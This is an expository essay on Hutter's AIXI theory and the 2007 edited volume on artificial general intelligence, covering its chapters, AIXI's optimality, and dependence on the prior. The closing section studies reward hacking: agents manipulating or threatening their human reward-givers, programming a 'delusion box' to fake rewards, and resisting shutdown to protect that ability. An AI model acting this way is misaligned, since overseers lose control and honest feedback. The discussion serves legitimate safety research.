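# Hutter's Universal Artificial Intelligence and Goertzel and Pennachin's Artificial General Intelligence

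## What are the two books, and what did they set out to do?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave if it made the best possible decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across many kinds of problem rather than one narrow domain. Springer published an early book on each. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2004 with a 2005 copyright date, is a monograph of about 300 pages in a series of texts on theoretical computer science. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, is an edited volume of about 500 pages in the series Cognitive Technologies. Its twelve chapters present competing approaches to general intelligence, and one of them is Hutter's introduction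 to his theory.

Hutter trained in computer science, took a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and wrote algorithms for a medical software company before joining IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics and had held several university posts. When *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared, he was running two software companies, Biomind and Novamente, with Pennachin as chief technology officer.

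### Agents, environments and programs

Hutter's theory describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. All the actions and percepts so far make up the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. The agent looks for the policy that brings the most total reward up to its horizon, the number of future cycles it counts.

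In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his chapter for the edited volume, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two computers that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each computer also has a private work tape. The two are symmetrical except that the environment gives the agent rewards. Hutter makes this distinction because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the machine what is good and bad, not the other way round.

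If the agent knows exactly how its environment works, and there are only finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, it can check every possible course of behavior and choose the best. If the environment is partly random but the agent knows the probabilities, it maximizes expected reward instead, as in ordinary decision theory. The problem is harder when the agent does not know the environment, and here Hutter uses the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Each program that might be producing the percepts starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts at about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. These weights form the universal prior. The agent discards any program whose output contradicts a new percept and uses the rest to predict what comes next. AIXI, the agent at the center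 of Hutter's book, maximizes expected total reward under this prior.

### The monograph

Hutter begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Hutter's page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that perfect chess would then be easy, because a program could search every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because nobody has stated precisely what the problem is. On this view, AI needed a definition before it needed faster computers, and Hutter offers AIXI as that definition.

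Hutter grants that intelligence has many aspects, including creativity, learning and the use of language, and that a formal definition covering them all looks difficult. But he holds that most if not all of them amount to pursuing a goal, or more exactly to maximizing some measure of utility. Agents can then be ranked by how well they do this, and there may be a best possible one. A reader who thinks that some part of intelligence has nothing to do with achieving goals will not accept that AIXI defines intelligence.

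Hutter's eight chapters build up to the AIXI agent and then examine it. Chapter 1 briefly summarizes the whole argument. Chapter 2 covers simplicity and uncertainty, and chapter 3 covers sequence prediction, where a predictor receives data but doesn't act. Chapter 4 is about agents that act in environments whose probabilities they know. Chapter 5 combines prediction and action in AIXI. In chapter 6, Hutter restates familiar tasks as environments for AIXI: predicting sequences, playing strategic games, finding the minimum of a function and learning from labeled examples. Because no computer can run AIXI exactly, in chapter 7 he constructs AIXItl, a computable variant limited to programs of length l and computing time t per cycle. Chapter 8 discusses less formal questions, including free will, the Turing test and agents that have bodies and can die.

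Hutter also used part of the book's earnings to offer prizes for solving its open problems. Most were worth 50 or 100 euros. The largest, up to 500 euros, was for proving how well AIXI performs within a finite time, not just in the long run. He called this one of the core open questions about AIXI.

### Giving a field its name

Goertzel and Pennachin complained instead that AI had started out to build a general thinking machine, and that most researchers had dropped this aim when it proved hard. In the volume's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they call what remained "narrow AI", meaning programs that each do one thing, such as play chess, diagnose diseases or prove theorems. Researchers often assumed that such programs would one day together form a mind. The editors doubted this because the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is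 often quite different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely describe an AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself. It can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. They preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because human ability is very uneven and a machine need not resemble a person. For their own work they used a shorter definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". This requires more than one goal and more than one environment, so a chess program, which pursues one complex goal in one narrow environment, does not qualify.

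The editors wrote that this body of research had no name and that they were naming it "artificial general intelligence". The phrase was older, and Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. In April 2002, Yudkowsky's announcement of his draft chapter already gave the book's working title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The volume attached the phrase to a group of researchers and their projects. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel still counted the precise definition of AGI among the things the field had to work out.

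### The twelve chapters

Most of the edited volume was several years old when it appeared. In the preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a later collection from IOS Press, Goertzel dates most of the material to 2002 and 2003. Hutter's chapter is dated 17 January 2003, so he finished it well before his monograph came out, even though the edited volume appeared two years after the monograph.

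The chapters after the editors' survey follow no strict order but fall into a few groups. The mathematical group has four chapters, one by Hutter, two by Jürgen Schmidhuber and one by Lukasz Kaiser. One of Schmidhuber's chapters covers his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which interleaves the running of all possible programs instead of finishing one before starting the next, and keeps its solutions to earlier tasks for reuse. Schmidhuber reported success on the Towers of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The editors judged this no small achievement for a method derived from abstract theory, though still very far from general intelligence. His other chapter presents the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Kaiser's chapter is also about searching for programs, and combines the construction of programs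 with a search for proofs about them.

Two chapters take the brain as a model. Peter Voss describes a2i2, a system in which several learning methods act on one shared network of artificial neurons. He planned to develop it through stages like those of a growing child or of evolving primates. Its senses and limbs would be mostly virtual, letting it perceive and act on the Windows desktop. Hugo de Garis proposed to evolve thousands of small neural circuits on special hardware and join them into an artificial brain, with a robot kitten as an early test.

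Vladimir Red'ko started at a lower level, with evolution. His simulated creatures look for food, mate and, in a second version, tell each other where the food is. No creature is clever alone, but the population adapts. Keith Hoyes argued that the core of the human mind is its ability to handle changing three-dimensional scenes, and that a machine should therefore begin with a 3D simulator. The editors called this daring and speculative. They added that even if Hoyes was right about people, a mind could be built around something else.

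#### Wang's logic of intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, starts from the opposite of Hutter's assumption. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must have a fixed processing capacity, face a time requirement on every task, and be open at any moment to new information on any subject, including information that contradicts what it already holds. A machine that never ran short of knowledge or resources would not need to adapt, so Wang would not call it intelligent, even if it were more useful than an intelligent one, as a pocket calculator is for sums.

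Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), stores its beliefs as links between terms, such as "raven → bird", which means that a raven is a kind of bird. Each belief has two numbers that summarize the evidence for and against it, rather than a single value of true or false. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the total amount of evidence, so it approaches 1 but never reaches it. Nine cases in favor and one against give a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91.

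Rules of inference then combine beliefs that share a term. Suppose NARS contains the beliefs "ravens are birds" and "birds are animals", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. Deduction gives "ravens are animals" with confidence 0.81. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", with the same numbers, induction gives "birds are black" with a confidence of only about 0.45. When the system later receives evidence about a swan, a revision rule merges it with the old evidence.

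NARS repeats a short cycle. It draws a concept from memory, then a task and a piece of knowledge stored under that concept, with higher-priority items more likely to be drawn. It applies whatever rules fit the pair, adjusts the priorities and puts everything back. When a store is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. The user gets the best answer found so far, and a better one may follow. NARS doesn't guarantee that any answer is correct, which Wang accepts as a consequence of working under real conditions. He reported that the project had produced several working prototypes since it began in 1983, and that the more advanced kinds of inference were still under development. More than twenty years later, *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) bases NARS on the same definition.

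#### Novamente

The editors estimated that about two-thirds of their own design, the Novamente AI Engine, came from existing narrow AI, including probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). They considered the way it combined its methods to be new. All the methods work on one shared store of knowledge at the same time and change each other's settings as they go, whereas in a looser combination, separate modules finish their work and then pass on the results. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that only integration as tight as Novamente's could produce general intelligence.

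Goertzel and Pennachin based their argument on human abilities. People can solve almost any sufficiently simple problem by general methods, but they do well on very complex problems only where the brain has special machinery, as it does for vision. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that researchers had more or less worked out the mathematics of general methods for small problems, and that the hard part of AGI was building a system that could support many specialized skills and let each one draw on those methods.

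The software was based on Goertzel's "psynet model", in which a mind is the set of patterns in a physical system such as a brain or a running computer. According to this theory, programmers cannot write the large structures of a mind directly, because those have to emerge through experience and contact with other minds. A newly finished Novamente would therefore need teaching, rather like an infant. People would draw and discuss shapes with it on a shared panel, or meet it in a virtual world, and it would learn which ways of reasoning suit which situations. Goertzel and Pennachin also saw no basic reason why such a system could not one day study its own source code and make itself smarter.

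About a quarter of the design existed as working code, which Biomind was using to analyze genetic and protein data. The editors expected to complete the rest in one to two years but did not. The chapters of the IOS Press volume, written in 2006, still describe an incomplete system, and they include an experiment in teaching Novamente to play fetch in a simulated world. Goertzel and Pennachin continued with the engineering approach and later described another architecture, CogPrime, in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, written with Nil Geisweiller.

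#### Yudkowsky's levels of organization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the closing chapter. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blames the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain intelligence as one equation can explain many physical effects. He compares intelligence to an animal's body, where the heart supplies the oxygen that keeps the whole system running, rather than serving a specific activity such as hunting. He argues that a mind also consists of many parts that do specialized internal jobs and depend on each other.

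He arranges these parts in five levels. The lowest is code, which does for a machine roughly what neurons do for a brain. The second is the sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing. The third is concepts. The mind notices what a group of experiences has in common and can then impose that quality on a new mental image. The fourth is thoughts, which are structures of concepts, typically sentences, that the mind builds for one occasion and discards. The highest is deliberation, a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans. Pennachin and Goertzel describe this as a detailed theory still in conceptual design, with no working program to test it.

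Yudkowsky's case for self-improving AI begins with evolution, which has no foresight. A complex organ can evolve only if each step gives an immediate advantage, so our ancestors accumulated a vast amount of specialized machinery before general intelligence appeared. Human designers can plan ahead and change several parts together. They could first build a crude but complete mind, whose intelligence could then help build more intelligence. Yudkowsky calls a system that keeps improving its own code this way a seed AI. Such a system could inspect and alter its own workings to a degree no human can. He warned that designs too close to the human brain, including neural networks, might be unable to exploit this ability.

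These claims are supported by argument but not by experiments, and Wang gives reasons for caution in the same volume. His own system, NARS, reasons by rules that stay fixed while it runs. He holds that complete self-modification is an illusion, because some level must always specify how the changes happen. He adds that although it is easy to let a program rewrite its source code, it is hard to do it right.

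### Define the ideal first, or build a system first

Yudkowsky's criticism of physics envy seems to apply directly to Hutter, since AIXI fits into a single equation, but its force depends on what the equation is for. AIXI would be hopeless as a blueprint, and Yudkowsky remarks that you can't learn how to build a bicycle from quantum electrodynamics either. Hutter, however, presents AIXI as a definition of the problem and a standard for practical programs to approach, and a definition can be simple even if every machine that approximates it is complicated.

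The editors took much the same view, which is why a book about engineering includes a chapter by Hutter. The chapter gently introduces the theory that is the monograph's whole subject, here presented as one approach among many, and refers readers to the monograph for the proofs. Pennachin and Goertzel called the work highly significant because, for anyone who accepts that intelligence means maximizing some function of a system's behavior, it reduces creating AGI to a problem of saving time and memory. They also thought AIXItl was impractical, since it essentially tries every program up to a given length before choosing one. And they noted that the theory applies to the physical world only if computers can in principle reproduce what physical systems do, which the physicist Roger Penrose, for one, denies.

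Wang and the editors disagree about how much resource use should count. By Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent, because it never runs short of resources. The editors found that hard to accept of an agent that can solve any problem at least as well as any real machine. As a compromise, they proposed a separate quantity, "efficient intelligence", for what a system achieves with severely limited resources. A program that scores 500 on some imagined test with 5,000 machines has more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficient intelligence. By that standard, AIXI and AIXItl are the most intelligent programs in the volume but not the most efficient. The compromise leaves room for research on both quantities, but it doesn't settle whether work on intelligence helps anyone increase efficient intelligence. The best evidence in the book that it might was the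 performance of Schmidhuber's OOPS on toy puzzles.

Christoph Strnadl made the same distinction in an early review of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He judged that Hutter had succeeded, as far as he could check, and that the problem was solved for mathematicians but still open for anyone who wanted to write the software. The theory is incomputable, and the approximations approach it very slowly, with no clear way to tell how close they are. Goertzel gave a similar verdict on the edited volume in the preface to its successor. He remembered some very nice mathematics that assumed nearly infinite computing power, alongside practical projects at an early stage, and he thought the field had since moved toward practice. The mathematical work also continued, and in 2024 Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a successor to the monograph, the textbook *An Introduction to Universal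 Artificial Intelligence*.

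## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it optimal?

Hutter arrives at AIXI in three steps. He works out how an agent should act in an environment it knows, adopts Solomonoff's prior for data from an unknown source, and then replaces the agent's knowledge of the environment with that prior.

### Building the agent

Suppose an agent knows the probability μ (mu) of every percept after every history and action. It can then plan backward from the last cycle on its horizon. For each action available in that cycle, it averages the reward over the percepts that might follow, and notes the best average. It then does the same for the cycle before, adding to each possible reward the best average available afterward, and continues back to the present. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and regards it as ordinary decision theory in new notation. The agent must count every reward up to its horizon. If a chess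 program were rewarded only for winning and looked one move ahead, it would have no basis for choosing between openings.

The universal prior uses a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. If someone fed U bits from coin flips, a particular program of ℓ bits would come up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a string of data is the chance that U's output starts with that string, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the programs that produce it. Hutter calls this prior ξ (xi). Short programs contribute most to the sum, so data with a simple explanation have a higher prior probability.

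Solomonoff proved that predictions from ξ converge to the true probabilities, μ, if a program can compute them. The expected squared errors of all the predictions sum to at most about 0.35 K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is at most about 350, plus the constant. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink toward zero.

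Finally, Hutter lets the programs read the agent's actions as they run, and replaces μ by ξ in the planning rule. AIXI's action in cycle k is then

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle in the horizon. Actions, observations and rewards are written a, o and r. The sum ranges over programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of the universal machine when it runs q on those actions.

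The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would output exactly this sequence of percepts when given this sequence of actions. The percept sequence includes those already received, so a program that contradicts the history contributes nothing. This is how AIXI learns. The parentheses contain the reward that the agent would collect from now on. Each Σ to their left averages over the percepts that might come, and each max picks the best action. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. The argmax at the front returns the best action, not its value. Noisy environments need no extra term, because *Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

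For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. (AIXI would have infinitely many left.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Under the 3-bit program, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. Under the 5-bit program, A gives 0 and B gives 3. With a horizon of one cycle, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so the agent chooses A. If A gives 0, this eliminates the 3-bit program, and the agent chooses B in the next cycle.

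With a horizon of two cycles, the agent also considers what it will learn from its first choice. Playing A twice regardless of the first result would bring 1.6 on average. But if A gives 1, the agent will repeat it and collect 2 in total, and if A gives 0, it will switch to B and collect 3. Starting with A is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, against 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 for starting with B. Information is valuable because it leads to better choices later, so AIXI explores when it expects exploring to increase its total reward, without any separate rule.

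### What Hutter proved and what he expected

In one sense AIXI is optimal by definition, because it is the agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents can still do better in particular environments, and it is harder to say how well AIXI does in the one it actually faces.

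Hutter proved that, in any environment with computable probabilities, the probabilities AIXI assigns to the next percept converge to the true ones as the history grows. But this holds only for the actions AIXI takes. Choosing well also requires accurate predictions for the actions it rejects, and Hutter points out that convergence along the actual history doesn't provide them.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He considered this necessary for optimality but not sufficient.

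A stronger theorem covers agents built like AIXI but with a prior over a narrower class of environments. If some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in the class, such an agent does too. Suitable classes include repeated games, classification tasks and bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because no policy can do this in all computable environments.

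Hutter shows why with an example about heaven and hell. There are two possible environments and two actions, and the first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle forever and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the effects are reversed. The agent has no information when it makes its first choice, so however intelligent it is, its choice leads to a reward of 0 forever in one of the two environments.

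Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent so heavily for a single uninformed mistake. He proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, and claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every environment "of relevance". He added the qualification because he couldn't rule out strange exceptions. His broadest statement, Claim 9 in the chapter, is a conjecture: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He meant that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, measured in cycles.

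Hutter supported it partly by surveying familiar tasks. In supervised learning, for instance, a teacher shows the agent questions with their answers. AIXI could learn the relation between them from the examples alone, and would need rewards only to learn to use that relation when a question came without an answer. An agent that learned from rewards alone would take far longer, because it would have to extract the whole relation from them.

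A proof of the claim would have to limit how much AIXI loses while it is still learning. Pure predictors have good limits of this kind, because each error eliminates about half of the programs. An agent, however, can face a problem like a combination lock. If only one of N actions is ever rewarded, any agent may need N − 1 failures to find it, so a combination that takes 20 bits to describe can require about a million failures. In general, the number of errors can grow like 2^K(μ), and a bound that large is useless for any realistic lifetime. A useful bound therefore has to assume more about the environment than simplicity. Hutter offers his largest prize for bounds of this kind. His page for the book marks one of the smaller prize problems as solved, but not this one.

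The definition also leaves the horizon open, which Hutter called its only significant arbitrariness. An infinite horizon can make the agent postpone reward forever. Suppose that √l consecutive days of work earn l days of holiday, and that only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working.

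### AIXItl

No computer can run AIXI. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a simple form of an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can calculate the predictor's forecast at each step and output whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable. AIXI relies on such a predictor, so it is missing from its own list of possible environments. A computer can approximate AIXI's next action and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

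Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, searches through policies instead of environments. In each cycle, every program within the limits of l bits and t steps outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Following the highest estimate would favor programs that overestimate, so Hutter admits only programs whose estimates provably never exceed their true expected reward under the universal prior. No program can compute that expected reward exactly, but a program can approximate it from below, so valid estimates can still be high.

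Before its first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length P and checks which are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own expected reward. It keeps those programs that are at most l bits long. In each cycle, it runs them all on the history, sets the estimate to zero for any program that takes more than t steps, and performs the action of the program with the highest estimate. It then receives the next percept.

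Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program that meets these limits, when success is measured by the programs' claims. A program that acts very well but can't prove a high claim for its actions might still be better. Control can also pass from one program to another at any cycle, and the new program has to continue from whatever situation the previous one left.

Each cycle takes time of order t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30. The setup takes time of order P² × 2^P, which is typically much longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter thought a direct implementation would be possible at best for toy problems.

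### The choice of universal machine

Hutter's chapter treats the choice of the universal machine U as a minor detail, which is reasonable for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the data whatever it predicts, so the data can correct a bad prior, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and a bad prior may keep it from ever taking the action that would correct that prior.

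Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a universal machine that gives a very large weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves just as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The agent would have to deviate to discover that its rewards continue, so its belief that they would stop never weakens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the one adjustable number in the construction, ε, is 0.01, the agent values any deviation at less than 0.01. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. In a task of guessing bits, it might be right only a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

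For agents with a finite horizon, Leike and Hutter also built an indifference prior. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which AIXItl takes no actions at all.

Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. If two policies differ at some point, there is a computable environment that from then on rewards one policy's choice and punishes the other's. So no policy can do at least as well as a different one in every environment.

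The same paper covers a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, w(ν) is the weight of ν under the universal prior, and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter meant this to capture the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI has the highest possible score, provided that the measure and AIXI use the same universal machine. On another machine AIXI can score close to 0 while the best policy scores close to 1. It is enough to give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. With yet another machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy there is.

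Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. This is a large concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI, though he and Leike still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a machine and some ordinary reference machine be able to imitate each other with short translation programs, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. The requirement would also still admit some dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the translation the other way is also short if the policy is simple.

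Sterkenburg has doubts even about prediction. For any given sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities differing by an arbitrarily large factor. He also questions whether the preference for short programs matters, since the proof that the predictor converges requires every candidate to have some weight but doesn't require simple ones to have more.

A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's exploring agent, BayesExp, has an average shortfall from the best achievable reward that tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI lacks this property. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful to its reward or extremely dangerous. An agent can also meet this optimality criterion by walking into a trap, where rewards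 are low but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

One can also accept that AIXI's optimality depends on the prior. Hutter suggested in his chapter that AIXI might be considered optimal by construction, which is how many statisticians regard the standard Bayesian solution to a bandit problem. This view is consistent, but it makes the whole theory rest on the choice of prior. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from the sources that matter and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

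### AIXI in 2026

Genewein and colleagues still use the Legg-Hutter measure as an ideal scale. Human-level AGI, which they define as about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, is one point on it. Superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, is well above that, and AIXI is at the top. They don't calculate any scores, since the measure, like AIXI, is uncomputable. They use it mainly to justify treating intelligence as a continuum.

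They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fairer to compare it with a model's architecture and training method, or to compare the finished model with AIXI after it has received the same training data. In their view, training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation of universal prediction, which gives some reason to think that current methods could achieve a great deal. They call the arguments for this incomplete and grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

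Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, replace AIXI's model-based design with a model-free one. AIXI plans using hypotheses about the environment, while much practical reinforcement learning is model-free and learns directly which actions lead to high reward. Their agent, AIQI, does this in the same general setting as AIXI. For each available action, it predicts the total reward over the next H cycles, using a weighted mixture of predictors much like Solomonoff's. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. Since the true total for a given cycle becomes known only H cycles later, AIQI learns from totals spaced at least H cycles apart.

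Kim and Lee proved that, for any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that its expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable from that point on. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4. The result holds whatever the predictors' starting weights, so a dogmatic prior could delay AIQI but not permanently prevent it from reaching this level. The proof requires the mixture to contain the correct predictor for AIQI's own behavior, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it.

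AIQI is weaker than AIXI when it has to learn from a history that another policy produced. AIXI learns to act optimally from such a history whenever any policy can, but AIQI may learn only what each action was worth to the policy that produced the history. AIQI's guarantee also covers only the rewards it can still reach. It could choose hell over heaven in the first cycle, and its performance from then on would still count as optimal.

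## Would AIXI take control of its own reward?

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted the reward to encourage. AIXI adds up the rewards in its percepts, and its formula doesn't restrict how those rewards come about. If an action makes the environment return high rewards without any useful work, AIXI has the same reason to take it as any other high-reward action.

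### Hutter's reply

Hutter raised the problem near the end of his 2003 chapter, in a discussion of robots that can break down or die. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who give them. He offered no remedy. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because anything more intelligent than humans can manipulate them.

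Hutter was more optimistic about cases with no humans to manipulate, such as when the rewards serve the agent's survival. He wrote that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback" in such cases, but thought it would probably resist because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs.

This reply works only if shutdown would come early and is likely enough. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per cycle, while tampering earns nothing for one cycle and then 1 per cycle. Over ten cycles, tampering earns 9 and honest work earns 7. If tampering leads to shutdown after the fifth cycle, it earns only 4, which is less than honest work. If shutdown comes after the ninth cycle, tampering still earns more, with 8. A chance of shutdown after the fifth cycle deters the agent only if it is above 40%.

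The agent may also be able to prevent the shutdown. If that takes one more cycle without reward, tampering brings 8, again more than honest work. So the threat of shutdown gives the agent a reason to behave well only as long as removing the threat would lose it more reward than behaving well does.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined the problem more systematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent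 control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents. All four plan as AIXI does but maximize different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, and AIXI is a special case of it.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a fixed goal as soon as possible, and judges from its observations whether it has done so.
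- The prediction-seeking agent maximizes the number of its inputs that it predicts correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant cycle.

None of the agents knows about the box at the start, but Ring and Orseau assume that each has explored enough to think a box is likely to exist.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, in every cycle. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward for leaving it alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum when there is no box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If leaving the box alone earns an average of 0.7, this threshold is about 77%.

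The goal-seeking agent chooses the box more readily, because it can have the box display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. The value of success halves with each cycle of delay, so if the honest route takes ten cycles and the faked one takes five, a chance of about 3% that the faked route works is enough for the agent to choose it. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something predictable, because the real world might surprise it.

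Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It can't eliminate any hypotheses about the inner environment by reading a sequence it wrote itself, and that environment is the complicated part it still has to learn about. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best suited to the real world, because it behaves as its designers intended. However, people can give a reward-seeking agent a task by rewarding it, while this agent pursues knowledge regardless of what they want, and nothing in its definition makes its experiments harmless.

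Ring and Orseau also compared the box with drugs, and their comparison weakens Hutter's. A person on drugs may lose the ability to reason or to notice danger. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it still receives accurate information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose that information because they have to replace their observations.

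#### When the world can overwrite the agent

So far the agents had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could read and change it. An infinitely fast outside computer still ran the code. They then defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

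They compared the two agents in a simple case. The code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. The best reinforcement-learning agent has the box report 1 as long as its original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces that code. Maximizing reward is therefore the same as surviving.

This argument assumes an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect the same of a learning agent in the long run, but they called their results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems. They also considered how a goal-seeking agent might secure a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Hutter expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but in this model the agent hacks its reward and then protects its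 ability to keep doing so.

### How AIXI treats its own death

Hutter's reply also depends on how bad death is for the agent, which AIXI's definition determines. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some of its candidate programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that such an agent treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

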